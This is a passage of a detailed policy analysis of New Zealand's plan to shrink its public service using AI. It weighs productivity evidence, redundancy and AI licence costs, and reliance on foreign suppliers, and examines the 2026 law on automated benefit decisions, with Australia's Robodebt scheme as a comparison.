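The order to double output explains little of the increase, which depended on how much each developer used AI. The gains kept growing as developers used it more. Willis's "basic expectation" may therefore have little effect unless staff have good tools and reasons to use them every day. Checking also grew with output, and the average number of review comments rose by roughly 40 per cent after the order.

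AI can increase the amount of code developers write by more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared AI users with similar developers who didn't use it. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But the same developers started only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches.

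The economists explain the gap as a "weak link" problem. A release needs someone to decide what to build, review the code, test it and approve it, and those stages hadn't sped up as much as writing the code. Demirer and colleagues measured this with the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which shows how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. They estimated a low elasticity of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all and a very high value would mean that the two are almost interchangeable.

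Government work has many stages like these. With AI, an analyst can draft a briefing in an hour instead of a day, but the briefing still needs a legal check, comments from other departments and a manager's approval. If a department's savings plan removes the people who do these checks, the remaining staff will face a backlog of AI drafts. This could easily happen, because ministers want to shrink the back office, which includes managers and legal staff.

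The economists also found that the extra apps in four major app stores did not increase total app use. This finding matters less for New Zealand, because a software company that produces more has to find people who want the extra software, while a benefits office only has to process roughly the same number of applications with fewer people.

Even the slower growth in releases, a 30 per cent increase in finished work, is almost twice the 15.7 per cent that each remaining public servant would have to achieve. The public service would therefore need to gain about half as much from AI as software developers have, averaged across all its jobs, including those that involve little writing or computer work. That seems achievable for many office jobs, but very optimistic as an average for the whole public service by 2029.

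### The case for expecting much larger gains

Optimists about the plan can fairly object that the British trials tested AI assistants, which help a person do a task, rather than agents, which can do most of it alone. Developers say, in an MIT Sloan economist's words, that agents can do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". An agent in a grants office might collect an applicant's documents, compare them with the criteria, ask for anything missing and draft a decision. The official would then spend ten minutes reviewing a case that used to take two hours. Gains like that in only 15 per cent of departments' work would be enough to cover the work of the staff removed.

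The target is also due in 2029, and models will keep improving until then. A plan for the 2029 workforce based on 2024 tools will almost certainly include too many people. New staff take years to recruit and train, so it makes sense to consider what AI will be able to do by the time they are fully productive.

Redesigning a service can save more than speeding up each part of it. Suppose someone who moves house has to tell four agencies, and an employee at each enters and checks the new address. An AI assistant might speed up each entry, but a shared record would make three of the four unnecessary. The Public Service Commission had this sort of change in mind when it told Goldsmith that New Zealand should offer "seamless and connected" services, with Singapore as its example. Roche's ambition is similarly broad, as the title of interest.co.nz's *Inside NZ's 'once in 40 year opportunity to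 redesign and reinvent'* suggests. RNZ reported that he argued the fragmented system imposes "massive" costs on the economy, so he expects benefits well beyond the government's wage bill.

Some British evidence also supports the ministers' choice of where to look for savings. Bolton and Ainsley (2026) argue in *Government may need to rethink its search area in the hunt* that automating conversations with the public brings fewer improvements than departments expect, and that larger savings probably lie in back-office work. They work for Baringa, a consultancy that advises on such projects, so they have an interest in departments starting more of them. But their argument makes sense, because a chatbot that answers a question about a benefit saves a phone call, while most of the labour may be in assessing the claim.

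Britain's tax department plans efficiency gains worth 13.1 per cent of its day-to-day budget by 2028/29, close to the share of work New Zealand needs to save. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, suggested in 2024 that AI could lead to the loss of one in five British public sector jobs, or 1.15 million posts, over a decade, according to *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026). The plan and the forecast show that other informed people consider gains of this size possible, but neither measures gains already made.

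The New Zealand Initiative, which favours smaller government, blames officials' caution for the lack of progress. Its short fictional sketch *The eleventh draft* (2026) is about eight officials redrafting a paper that recommends against adopting AI. They dismiss AI because studies have found productivity gains of only 10 to 20 per cent, mostly in settings unlike a policy team. The junior analyst's friend, a financial adviser, points out that gains of that size would deliver the government's cuts.

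If AI made staff 10 per cent more productive, the 55,000 people left after the cuts could do the work of 60,500, about 3,200 too few to cover the work done before. With a 20 per cent gain, they could do the work of 66,000, which is more than enough. The gain needed to break even is about 16 per cent. Every department would have to achieve this gain, though, including those that mostly employ people to guard prisoners or visit families.

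At the end of the story, the analyst pays for an AI account and finishes a night's work on her colleagues' comments in 20 minutes. (Using a personal account for government papers would be a security problem in a real ministry.) Her paper still needs a thirteenth review. AI saved her evening but didn't get the paper finished any sooner, which is the weak-link problem again. The department would save far more by having fewer than eight people review a paper, which it could have done before AI existed.

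The essay is still persuasive about the downsides of delay. If officials insist on proof from settings exactly like their own, they will always be judging tools that have since been replaced, as the British trials show. The best response is probably to run more trials with current models and measure finished work as well as time.

### Whether the gains will arrive by 2029

Capable AI will help the plan only if departments can use it soon enough. If public servants were saving no time with AI in mid-2026, their daily saving would have to grow by about 20 minutes each year to reach 61 minutes by mid-2029. Each year's increase would roughly equal the entire saving the Department for Work and Pensions measured. Departments have already started using AI, so the increase needed each year may be smaller.

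Tilo reported a warning in the Cabinet papers that gains from AI could be slow, and Britain's experience supports it. Fourteen months after the cross-government Copilot trial ended, the British Treasury was setting up a panel of outside experts, including IBM and the Tony Blair Institute, to help departments use AI more widely. The Treasury said there was already evidence about what worked, and that the challenge was to adopt new ways of working quickly.

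The way New Zealand's government organises its digital work is another obstacle. The rapid review that Roche commissioned found that the government-wide system for delivering digital projects was not working effectively, according to Wray in *New Zealand government needs a digital ‘reset’, rapid review finds*. Good AI models don't help much with this. An AI agent can't check an applicant's income against tax records if the two departments involved haven't agreed to connect their systems, or if one of them keeps the information in a form the agent can't read.

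If AI is delayed, departments will still have to keep to their smaller budgets, probably by making people wait longer or stopping some activities. Officials told ministers that relying on a staff cap alone could reduce the quality of services and lead to "potential regulatory failures", RNZ reported. Allen and colleagues write that restructuring departments, cutting staff and expanding AI all at once could leave gaps in expertise just as departments need more of it to oversee the new systems.

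The safest order would be to introduce the tools, measure the time they save and then cut the posts. Officials suggested 2031, which would have left more time for this. But there is a serious argument for setting the cuts first, which is that a smaller budget forces managers to use the time saved to reduce spending. In the British trials, staff found other uses for that time, and no manager had a reason to stop them. If departments can keep every hour that AI frees, the government may pay for the tools for years without reducing its wage bill.

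Some financial pressure is probably necessary, but the size and timing of the cuts should depend on how much time AI is saving. At present, the percentage cuts for 2027/28 and 2028/29 are the same for a department that automates half its processing as for one whose new system is two years late.

### Whether any other country has done this

Duane Leo, national secretary of the PSA, said there was "no evidence that any country has used AI to replace public sector workers" on the scale the government was counting on. He also said the union welcomed AI that makes public servants more productive.

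British government departments plan efficiency gains of £13.8 billion a year by 2028/29, equal to 4.0 per cent of their planned day-to-day budgets. New Zealand is cutting most agencies' baselines by 12 per cent over a similar period. Nearly two-thirds of the British total comes from higher productivity in the National Health Service, which will keep the money to treat more patients. Some of the Home Office's gains won't release any cash. Officials judged the digital and AI plans credible overall, provided departments keep investing in them, but the British civil service was still growing in early 2026.

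The United States government shrank its federal civilian workforce by more than 200,000 in 2025, around a tenth of the total, mostly by encouraging people to resign or retire and by dismissing others. It was promoting AI at the time, but the staff left within months, far too quickly for AI to have taken over most of their work first. The cuts were faster than those New Zealand plans, but they are not evidence that AI can replace the staff removed.

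Canada is a closer match. In its November 2025 budget, the government planned to reduce the federal public service to about 330,000 people by 2028/29, roughly 10 per cent below its recent peak, and to use AI to make its operations more efficient. The cut is proportionally smaller than New Zealand's. It also runs on almost the same timetable, so it can't yet serve as a precedent.

Headcount alone is a poor measure of success because agencies can outsource the work of the staff they lose. Australia's previous government capped staff numbers, and by 2021/22 agencies were paying A$20.8 billion for outsourced work equal to 53,900 full-time staff, according to the Australian Government. The current government abolished the cap and has a political interest in criticising it, but the figures come from an audit.

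Leo's claim therefore seems correct, but it doesn't count heavily against the plan. The models that might make replacement possible are too new for any country to have finished such a programme, and the first country to succeed will do so without a precedent. The lack of a precedent is a stronger reason to doubt New Zealand's three-year timetable, because nobody knows how long a government needs to use good AI to reduce its staff.

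## Costs that the $2.4 billion figure leaves out

The fourth premise of the government's case is that the savings exceed the costs. The $2.4 billion is a gross saving, which is the reduction in spending before the costs of making the cuts are subtracted. The net saving is what remains after subtracting them. For example, if a department abolishes a post that costs $110,000 a year, pays the employee $61,100 in redundancy and spends $10,000 a year on software to do the work, its gross saving is $110,000 a year. Its net saving is $38,900 in the first year and $100,000 in each later year.

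The ministers' figure comes from multiplying agencies' budgets by fixed percentages, so it can't include redundancy pay, software or the cost of mergers. The New Zealand Treasury does calculate a net cost for the whole Budget, subtracting $1.7 billion of savings and revenue from $3.8 billion of new spending to get $2.1 billion a year. That calculation shows how much new spending the savings and revenue offset, but not how much it costs to achieve the savings.

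The Treasury can still save the full $2.4 billion while agencies bear these costs. An agency that has to fund redundancy pay from a smaller budget will cut something else, use money left over from the previous year, or ask for more in a later Budget. In a small example from her Cabinet paper on digital government, which the Public Service Commission released, Collins asked Cabinet to let two departments carry unspent money into 2026/27 to pay for moving the government's digital staff from one to the other.

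### The Victoria University argument

Allen and colleagues, the three Victoria University of Wellington researchers, argue that a smaller public service could cost New Zealanders more overall. Their essay isn't set out as a formal argument, but it has five main steps:

1. Mergers and job cuts drive out people who know how government works.
2. Cutting consultants at the same time removes the outside experts who could fill the gap.
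3. Merging departments and adopting AI both increase the need for specialist knowledge and oversight.
4. Departments may therefore come to depend on AI suppliers, without the laws and rules to manage them.
5. Services get worse, so the public service is cheaper but not more efficient.

The first step is plausible, though it is hard to say how much knowledge departments would lose. The researchers cite work by Annika Naschitzki, a graduate of their school, who counted 484 restructurings in the public sector between 2018 and 2021. This suggests that departments already lose a lot of knowledge through restructuring, though it could also mean they have learned to cope. The essay doesn't give the cost of any of these restructurings.

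The second step looked stronger in May than it does now, because departments' spending on contractors and consultants rose in 2025/26. The third is the most convincing, because a department that merges its payroll, loses a seventh of its staff and introduces AI needs more people who understand its old systems, at least for a few years. The fourth is more speculative, since many organisations use commercial software without letting the supplier make their decisions.

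For the last step of their argument, the researchers quote Ed Humpherson, head of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, who says that efficiency depends on the quality of outputs as well as the cost of inputs. He is right, but his point could also favour the government. If AI made services faster and more accurate, the plan would be worth more than $2.4 billion.

The essay gives no dollar figure for any of these costs, so it can't show that they exceed the savings. Some of them could be estimated.

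### Redundancy payments

Departments made 597 people redundant in the year to June 2026, at a total cost of $36.5 million, or an average of $61,100 each, according to the Public Service Commission's *Workforce costs*. The year before, during the previous round of cuts, they paid a record $80.4 million to a record 1,533 people.

In October 2024, after departments had paid $48.8 million to 865 people, the PSA union warned in *Toll on public service coming clearer* that this cost would grow to "hundreds of millions of dollars". The three amounts add up to $166 million, which is not quite that much, but the new plan would probably raise the total enough to make the prediction true.

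The future redundancy bill depends mostly on how many people leave voluntarily. Willis told 1News, in *'We can't just stay still'*, that some of the reduction would come from not replacing them: "This isn't all people being given a 'don't come Monday'." Attrition helped less in the last round than that suggests. Departments made roughly 2,400 people redundant over about two years, while the workforce shrank by about 3,000 from its peak, or about four redundancies for every five posts cut.

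The ratio was so high partly because departments kept hiring for other jobs. The Ministry of Social Development made 86 people redundant in the year to June 2026, more than any other department, while its total staff grew by 309.

At the same ratio, a reduction of 8,912 posts would mean about 7,000 redundancies and cost about $430 million. If departments managed with only 3,000 redundancies, the cost would be $183 million. The Cabinet papers Tilo reported suggest that departments would have to remove 11,300 existing posts to make room for newly funded roles. If every one of those was a redundancy, the cost would be $690 million. All three costs are less than the $892 million the government expects to save each year from 2028/29. The savings from removing a post would cover an average redundancy payment in under seven months, provided the department doesn't fill the post again.

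### AI licences and usage charges

The cost of AI is harder to estimate. In *Deploying AI could cost more than employing people*, Andhov (2026), a law professor at the University of Auckland, compares AI to a subscription. Agencies pay licence fees, pay again each time they use some systems, and may have to pay for changes when the supplier alters its product. Andhov asked for a full Treasury projection of these costs.

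The day after Willis's speech, Labour asked Goldsmith in Parliament what the rollout and licences would cost. He replied, "I don't have that exact figure at the moment, but of course it varies" (Pennington, *Replacing public servants with AI could come with hidden costs, critics warn*). He said departments had a wide variety of arrangements, which the government was replacing with a centrally guided system. According to *The government is betting on AI* (McGregor, 2026), he had not seen a cost-benefit analysis either.

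Ministers would have had trouble adding up the cost of AI because departments hadn't decided what to buy. The head of the Prime Minister's department had called for "muscular adoption" of AI, but in early May the department had only the basic version of Copilot on its computers and was about to try the licensed version with 20 people (Cassidy, 2026, *Progress on DPMC's AI Adoption*). That month, someone asked the Public Service Commission which AI it was considering for the next year and whether this would reduce its staff. The Commission replied in June that the information did not exist because it had made no specific decisions (Dirks, 2026, *Information request regarding Artificial Intelligence*).

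Ordinary licences are cheap compared with salaries. Microsoft launched the business version of Copilot in 2023 at US$30 per user a month, or roughly NZ$600 a year. At that price, licences for 55,000 people would cost about $33 million a year, less than 4 per cent of the annual savings from 2028/29.

AI agents that process cases could cost much more, because suppliers usually charge for them by use. Even so, AI would have to cost about $16,200 a year for every remaining public servant, or 27 times the Copilot price, to cancel out the $892 million.

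Andhov argues that AI companies are charging far less than their real costs to win customers, so prices will rise. That may be true of some products, but even if the price of a basic licence tripled, licences for the whole public service would cost only about $100 million a year.

Australia's spending suggests a similar scale. Its federal government has set aside A$225.2 million over four years for AI in its public service, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026). In New Zealand dollars, that is a little over a tenth of the $2.4 billion, and it covers a much larger workforce. Most of it, A$166.4 million, pays for expanding a shared AI platform and for building and testing an assistant for public servants. Another A$28.9 million goes to a central team that promotes the use of AI, A$22.1 million to training and workforce planning, and A$7.7 million to governance.

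This budget mainly covers the cost of getting started. The next trial of the assistant will support up to 20,000 people, not the whole workforce, and the plan's funding drops to A$0.4 million a year from 2029/30. The budget is therefore a poor basis for estimating what AI will cost to run once everyone uses it.

The New Zealand Treasury (2026) lists just over $50 million in 2026/27 for leading digital transformation across government. Part of that moved with existing staff from the Department of Internal Affairs, so it isn't all new money.

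### Merging departments and their computer systems

An AI agent can't do much with records that are incomplete or locked in an old system, so departments may have to repair their data and replace some systems first. Unnamed analysts in Waatea News' *Growing Alarm Over Government Push Toward AI-Driven Public Services* (2026) said merging and upgrading systems and retraining staff could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimate is very rough, but a cost of that size would be unsurprising, since agencies had already planned to invest $13 billion in technology.

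Past projects suggest a serious risk of overspending. Prebble (2026), a former minister, recalls warning the police against INCIS, a large computer system, and suggesting word processors and touch-typing lessons instead. The police went ahead after he left the portfolio, but eventually abandoned the system, which cost around $100 million. Prebble expects custom-built AI systems to go over budget too, and thinks they may even require more public servants.

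A Canadian payroll failure is more relevant, because payroll is one of the systems New Zealand wants departments to share. Canada's government expected its automated payroll system, Phoenix, to save C$70 million a year. It has instead spent C$4.34 billion trying to fix the system, according to the magazine Policy Options. That equals 62 years of the promised savings. Canada's federal workforce is about six times the size of the public service New Zealand is aiming for, so a proportionate failure would cost New Zealand about C$720 million, or roughly NZ$900 million.

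Neither project used modern AI, and critics naturally pick the worst cases. The programme's greatest financial risk may come from its ordinary software, because a department can cancel the licence for a ready-made AI assistant that doesn't work, but it can't stop paying staff it has moved onto a faulty payroll system.

These projects can also succeed. *Replacing jobs with AI*, a Public Sector Network article by someone who helped lead an effort to simplify technology inside New Zealand's government, says the savings were real but took dedicated teams, sustained funding and time. The article is sceptical of cutting staff first. Its examples of successful AI include a Swedish municipality that automated repeat welfare applications and a British tool that analysed 50,000 consultation responses in two hours. In both cases the staff kept their jobs and moved to other work, so the wage bill didn't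 fall.

Mergers have costs even when the software works. Managers have to redesign jobs, move offices and align pay, and staff spend months applying for their own positions. Duane Leo of the Public Service Association (2026) said every restructure "drives experienced people out the door" and slows important work for years. "For years" may be an exaggeration, but one reorganisation can quickly follow another. The November proposal to shrink the government's digital agency came seven months after the agency opened. It would cut the agency's permanent roles from 158, of which 24 were vacant, to 113, according to union figures reported by News Wire.

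### Checking, mistakes and lost expertise

Andhov also counts the cost of the people, often expensive, who have to check AI's work, correct it and deal with the public when it goes wrong. If each of 55,000 public servants spent 15 minutes a day checking, the time would be worth about $200 million a year. If an estimate of the hours AI saves already allows for checking, subtracting this amount would count it twice. The government also already pays for this time in salaries, so it adds to spending only if departments have to hire more people or keep posts they had planned to cut.

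The cost of fixing mistakes is much less predictable, because it ranges from almost nothing for a wrong sentence in a letter to far more for a wrong rule in a payment system, which can affect thousands of people before anyone notices. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Andhov cites, is the best-known example. Staff cuts can also cause expensive errors without any AI, as the PSA says happened with benefit payments at the Ministry of Social Development. The ministers' figure includes no allowance for either kind of error.

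Losing expert staff could increase all of these costs. Andhov points out that departments need people who can read a complicated contract, challenge a supplier, test a system and shut it down if it makes bad decisions. These are mostly back-office jobs, the kind the government wants to cut. A good contract lawyer could save a department more than a year's salary by spotting a clause that lets a supplier double its price.

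Natural attrition is the cheapest way to shrink a department because it avoids redundancy pay, but managers don't choose who leaves, and the first to resign may be those with the best offers elsewhere. Redundancy costs more but lets managers keep the people they most need. A department that relies entirely on attrition may save $61,100 on a post but lose the only person who understands its benefits software.

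### Lower tax and higher benefit payments

When a public servant loses a job and doesn't find another, the government stops paying a salary but also stops receiving tax on it. Based on the Public Service Commission's figures for salary costs and staff numbers, the average base salary is about $105,000, and the income tax on that is roughly $25,000. The government may also have to pay an unemployment benefit.

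Willis told 1News that the government had not modelled the effect of the job cuts on benefit numbers. She didn't rule out that some of those affected would need a benefit. She called the labour market dynamic and public servants "smart, hardworking and qualified", and expected many to find "exciting jobs in the private sector". She blamed unemployment on high interest rates and the economic downturn rather than public service cuts.

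Her optimism is reasonable for many of them, because people with experience in law, finance or technology can usually find work. But it would have been easy to estimate the cost for those who can't. If a benefit costs $20,000 a year, each person out of work costs the government $45,000 a year in benefits and lost tax. If 7,000 people each took six months to find a job, the total would be about $158 million. The true figure could be lower, since someone whose partner earns a good income may get no benefit.

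Avoiding redundancies doesn't remove this cost completely. When a department leaves a post empty after a resignation, the person it would have hired has to find a job elsewhere, which may be difficult in Wellington if every department is doing the same.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Labour also asked Goldsmith whether the government would use local or overseas AI. He said he knew of no local provider "in the scale of Claude or Copilot", according to Pennington. Two American companies, Anthropic and Microsoft, make Claude and Copilot. Seymour then asked, apparently as a joke, whether the public service would make its own silicon chips. Goldsmith answered that New Zealand should sell what it does well and buy what others do better.

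This matches official policy. MBIE's *Uptake focus*, part of the national AI strategy, says that developing a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind behind these assistants, often costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It recommends that New Zealand adapt other countries' models to local problems. On cost alone, this is hard to dispute, since a country with 55,000 core public servants would pay more to build a rival to Claude than to use Claude.

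The disadvantage is that more public money goes overseas. Andhov shares this concern, and so does Knott in *Localised LLMs for NZ*, which favours developing models locally. Sending money overseas has a small effect on the Budget. The government gets back nearly a quarter of a public servant's $105,000 salary as income tax, but it would probably get back much less of the same amount paid to a foreign supplier. An AI system that cost as much as the employees it replaced would therefore leave the government worse off.

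A department that has built its processes around one supplier's model and cut the staff who used to do the work can't easily refuse a higher price. The supplier could also withdraw the product, or a foreign government could cut off access. According to Jarvis's seminar slides, *Public Sector AI*, the United States barred non-citizens from using Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, from 12 June 2026 until 30 June. An 18-day interruption would be a nuisance for staff who draft letters with AI, but much more serious for an office that relied on the model to process benefit claims.

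Andhov writes that American authorities can demand information held by American companies, even if it belongs to people in New Zealand. That could include tax records, benefit histories and medical notes. Storing the data in New Zealand would help with security and reliability, but American law may still apply if an American company runs the servers.

Australia has a partial solution. Its Department of Finance says agencies can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral through one government-run connection, with the processing done in Australia. If one supplier raises its price or disappears, an agency can switch to another without negotiating a new contract. New Zealand could copy this at modest cost and also run downloadable models on its own servers for sensitive work.

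### An illustrative net calculation

The table below compares the costs that can be roughly estimated with the savings for the four years to 2029/30. The system costs are guesses. The middle one is at the lower end of the "hundreds of millions" in Waatea News, and the high one assumes a failure on the scale of Canada's Phoenix. The AI costs assume that all 55,000 staff have paid access from the first year, though departments will probably take longer to provide it.

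| Four years to 2029/30 | Low costs | Middle costs | High costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross saving | $2,389m | $2,389m | $2,389m |
| Redundancy, at $61,100 each | $183m (3,000 people) | $428m (7,000 people) | $690m (11,300 people) |
| AI for 55,000 staff | $132m ($600 a year each) | $330m ($1,500 a year each) | $1,100m ($5,000 a year each) |
| Merging and connecting systems | $100m | $300m | $900m |
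| Lost tax and benefits for those made redundant, at $45,000 a year | $34m (three months out of work) | $158m (six months) | $509m (one year) |
| Total costs | $449m | $1,216m | $3,199m |
| Net saving | $1,940m | $1,173m | –$810m |

In the middle case, the government keeps about half of the $2.4 billion. In the high case, it loses money over the four years, but that requires everything to go badly at once.

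The calculation leaves out mistakes, lost expertise and any change in service quality, because there is no good way to price them yet. It also counts all system costs as extra, although departments would have had to replace some old systems anyway.

### Which costs could reverse the result

Four years is a short period for judging the plan, because most of the costs occur once and the savings continue. From 2030/31 the only recurring cost in the table is AI, and the government would save about $860 million a year in the low case, $810 million in the middle case and $617 million in the high case. Even in the high case, the government would recover its losses during 2031/32, as long as later governments didn't rehire the staff.

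Falling AI prices are also likely to help the government. The cost of using a model for a given task has fallen quickly for several years, so a department that now pays $5 to process a document may pay much less by 2029. Its total bill could still rise if it uses AI for far more tasks. Jarvis raises this possibility, citing the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient can increase total use of it. But departments would presumably pay for the additional tasks only if they thought them worthwhile.

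Keeping the present arrangements is expensive too. If a dozen departments each have an ageing payroll system, they will have to pay for a dozen replacements unless they pay for one shared system. Collins told Cabinet that, judging by other countries, the economic benefits of central digital services, such as credentials and data exchange, could reach 2 per cent of GDP. That would be more than $8 billion a year. This upper limit is probably optimistic, but a tenth of it would roughly match the annual savings from the budget cuts. However, most of the benefit would go to people and businesses, and the government could pursue it without cutting 8,700 posts.

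Redundancy pay, ordinary AI licences and a temporary rise in unemployment are therefore very unlikely to make the plan lose money, though they could delay the savings by a year or two. A failed payroll or benefits system could wipe out several years of savings, especially if departments had already lost the people who knew how to repair it. Heavy use of AI agents could do the same if prices rose and departments had no other supplier.

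Lower tax collection may be the most underrated risk. New Zealand collects well over $100 billion in tax a year, so a fall of less than 1 per cent would cancel out the whole $892 million. Inland Revenue is not exempt from the budget cuts or the staff target. If it meets them by losing tax investigators, the lost revenue could be several times what it saves on their salaries.

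## Automated decisions and responsibility for errors

Critics object more strongly to systems that decide cases than to systems that draft text, mainly because the errors are harder to catch before they do harm. An official can correct a mistake in a letter drafted by Copilot before it goes out, but a person whose benefit is wrongly stopped by a computer may find out only when a rent payment fails. Sinclair (2026) points out in *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?* that people also can't opt out of dealing with the government. A beneficiary can't switch to another welfare ministry the way a customer can leave a bank whose software makes bad decisions.

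### What counts as an automated decision

The Ministry of Social Development's Automated Decision-Making Standard defines an automated decision as one within an automated process that has "no substantial human involvement". The Standard took effect on 7 May 2026 and appears in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). At least three kinds of system could make such decisions, and they go wrong in different ways.

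A fixed rule might continue a benefit for another year if the client confirms that nothing has changed. Anyone can read the rule, and the same facts always produce the same result. Mistakes come from a badly written rule or from wrong information about the client.

A statistical score uses past cases to estimate how likely something is, such as a 70 per cent chance that a client has undeclared income. Even if the score is accurate, 30 out of every 100 people who receive it have no undeclared income. If investigators used to check one group more often than others, the score may also repeat that pattern.

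A language model could read a client's letter and judge whether the client had a good reason for missing a deadline. It can deal with circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But it may treat two similar letters differently, and its explanation may not match how it actually produced the answer.

The ministry's standard covers fixed rules and patterns found by machine learning, but does not mention language models. The ministry says it currently automates only decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, says in *Modernising our processes* that this "is not generative AI". Headlines about AI deciding people's benefits therefore misrepresent current practice.

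The definition is hardest to apply when a person nominally makes the decision. Suppose a system recommends suspending a payment and an official clicks "approve" ten seconds later without reading the file. The system has effectively made the decision, but the standard doesn't say how much human involvement is "substantial".

This gap matters because the standard calls for substantial human involvement when managers can't sufficiently reduce bias in an automated process. The decision then no longer counts as automated, so the standard stops applying to it. If a ten-second click counted as substantial involvement, a manager could keep a biased system and avoid the safeguards.

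A better test is whether the official has the information, time and authority to reach a different decision. The ministry could check this by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong and seeing whether anyone rejects it. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a discussion paper for the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests that officials record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. This is meant to counter "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a computer even when there are signs that it is wrong. Recording a view first would also use up much of the time the system saves, so it makes most sense for decisions that could do serious harm.

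### The law passed in May 2026

The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill had its first and third readings on the same day, 29 May 2026, under urgency. The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, which criticises the bill in *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, says it skipped the select committee stage, where the public can comment. Most of the bill took effect on 1 July.

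The ministry could already automate some decisions, such as renewing unemployment benefits for people who still met all the criteria, but only for four types of matter listed in the law. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* repeals that list. It lets the ministry approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under any legislation the ministry administers, including the law on the state pension. The power also covers assistance programmes that have no legislation of their own.

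The ministry plans much narrower uses than the power allows. The table shows the main ones listed in its disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (Ministry of Social Development, 2026).

| Process | If the client responds and nothing has changed | If the client doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of certain benefits | The system continues the payment | The system suspends the payment |
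| Review of medical evidence | The system processes the new certificate | The system suspends the payment |
| A client's child turns 18 | The child stays on the benefit if still dependent and studying | The system removes the child, which can reduce or end the payment |

Clients get at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. If they haven't responded eight weeks after a suspension, the ministry cancels the benefit, although people on the state pension or a veteran's pension have two years. When a client reports a change, staff assess it. Staff also look first at some cases that might contain a hidden error, such as a client who has declared no change in income for three years.

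Even these simple checks can have serious consequences. On 1 July the ministry announced in the New Zealand Gazette that it would automate reviews of the orphan's benefit and the unsupported child's benefit, which support people raising children whose parents can't care for them. If a carer misses a message, the system can suspend the benefit.

The ministry says it intends to use the power to apply set criteria, but the bill doesn't limit the power to that. The ministry could probably introduce a statistical score later without going back to Parliament.

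### The government's reasons

In the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), Louise Upston, the social development minister, said the law would help the welfare system deliver support "efficiently, consistently, and sustainably". She said it didn't change who was eligible for help. Officials questioned by MPs about the law in June called automating some benefit decisions a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026).

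The argument for automating the simplest cases is strong. If a client confirms that nothing has changed, a case manager adds little by reading the same details and pressing a button. The ministry wants its staff to spend that time on work such as talking to clients about jobs.

That is a good use of their time, but it doesn't reduce the number of jobs. The ministry expects this law and an earlier one on yearly reviews to save a net $158 million over five years. Within the new law, it expects only the change for children turning 18 to save money, about $20.5 million. Those savings presumably come from paying less in benefits. The law is therefore weak evidence that automation can replace the staff the government plans to cut.

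### Safeguards and appeals

The law requires the ministry's standard to cover seven topics, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight. The standard of 7 May already had a section on each of them, so the law adds few protections on these topics, but it does stop the ministry from dropping them. It also requires the ministry to consult the Human Rights Commission and the Privacy Commissioner about the standard, though neither can veto it.

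The standard requires the ministry to tell clients what the system decided, who is accountable and how to challenge the decision. A person must handle any challenge and be able to look beyond the automated step. Clients can also go to a benefits review committee and then to an appeal authority or the courts. Sinclair's claim that New Zealanders have no right to challenge AI-specific harms in court is therefore too pessimistic, at least about benefit decisions.

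An appeal is a weak safeguard because it usually comes after the payment has stopped. Someone with no savings needs the money that week, and people who missed the ministry's first message may also miss the next one.

Every automated process also has a "business owner", an official who is accountable for it. This should make it harder to blame the computer. But the business owner can accept any remaining risk of bias, as well as legal risks when automating decisions that involve discretion. The chief executive can approve exceptions to the standard. These officials also have to meet savings targets, and they don't lose their own income if the system is wrong.

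The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) had asked the ministry to review its standard before an earlier expansion of automated decisions. In 2026 it supported the stronger safeguards but was still concerned about how broad the new power was. The committee that advises the government on drafting laws also raised the risks of such a broad provision, and the ministry strengthened oversight in response.

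The ministry's own quality panel found that an update to its impact analysis only partially met the required standard, because consultation had been limited. Writing for the Green Party, Menéndez March (2026), in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, called the law "a deliberate choice" to make help harder to get. The public documents support the concern that people will lose payments they are entitled to, but not the claim about motive.

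### How Robodebt created false debts

Under the Robodebt scheme of 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and correctly reported no income during 13 fortnights on a benefit. Averaging their earnings over the year would assign them A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person owed nothing.

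Officials had previously done much more to check such differences themselves, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people on this basis. In 2019, it conceded in court that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

In 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't comply with the law, but Cabinet approved the scheme without being told that it needed new legislation.

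Sinclair writes that the Australian government expected the scheme to save $1.7 billion but has instead paid $2.4 billion so far, apparently in Australian dollars. She calls the payments compensation, but the total probably includes refunds and cancelled debts.

### Which of Robodebt's causes could recur in New Zealand

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. Its mistake was to calculate debts from averaged past income, which better AI would not necessarily have prevented. New Zealand's new reviews are unlikely to repeat that mistake because they ask clients about their present circumstances instead of averaging past income. Parliament has also authorised the ministry to automate decisions, which removes one possible legal problem but doesn't make an incorrect decision lawful.

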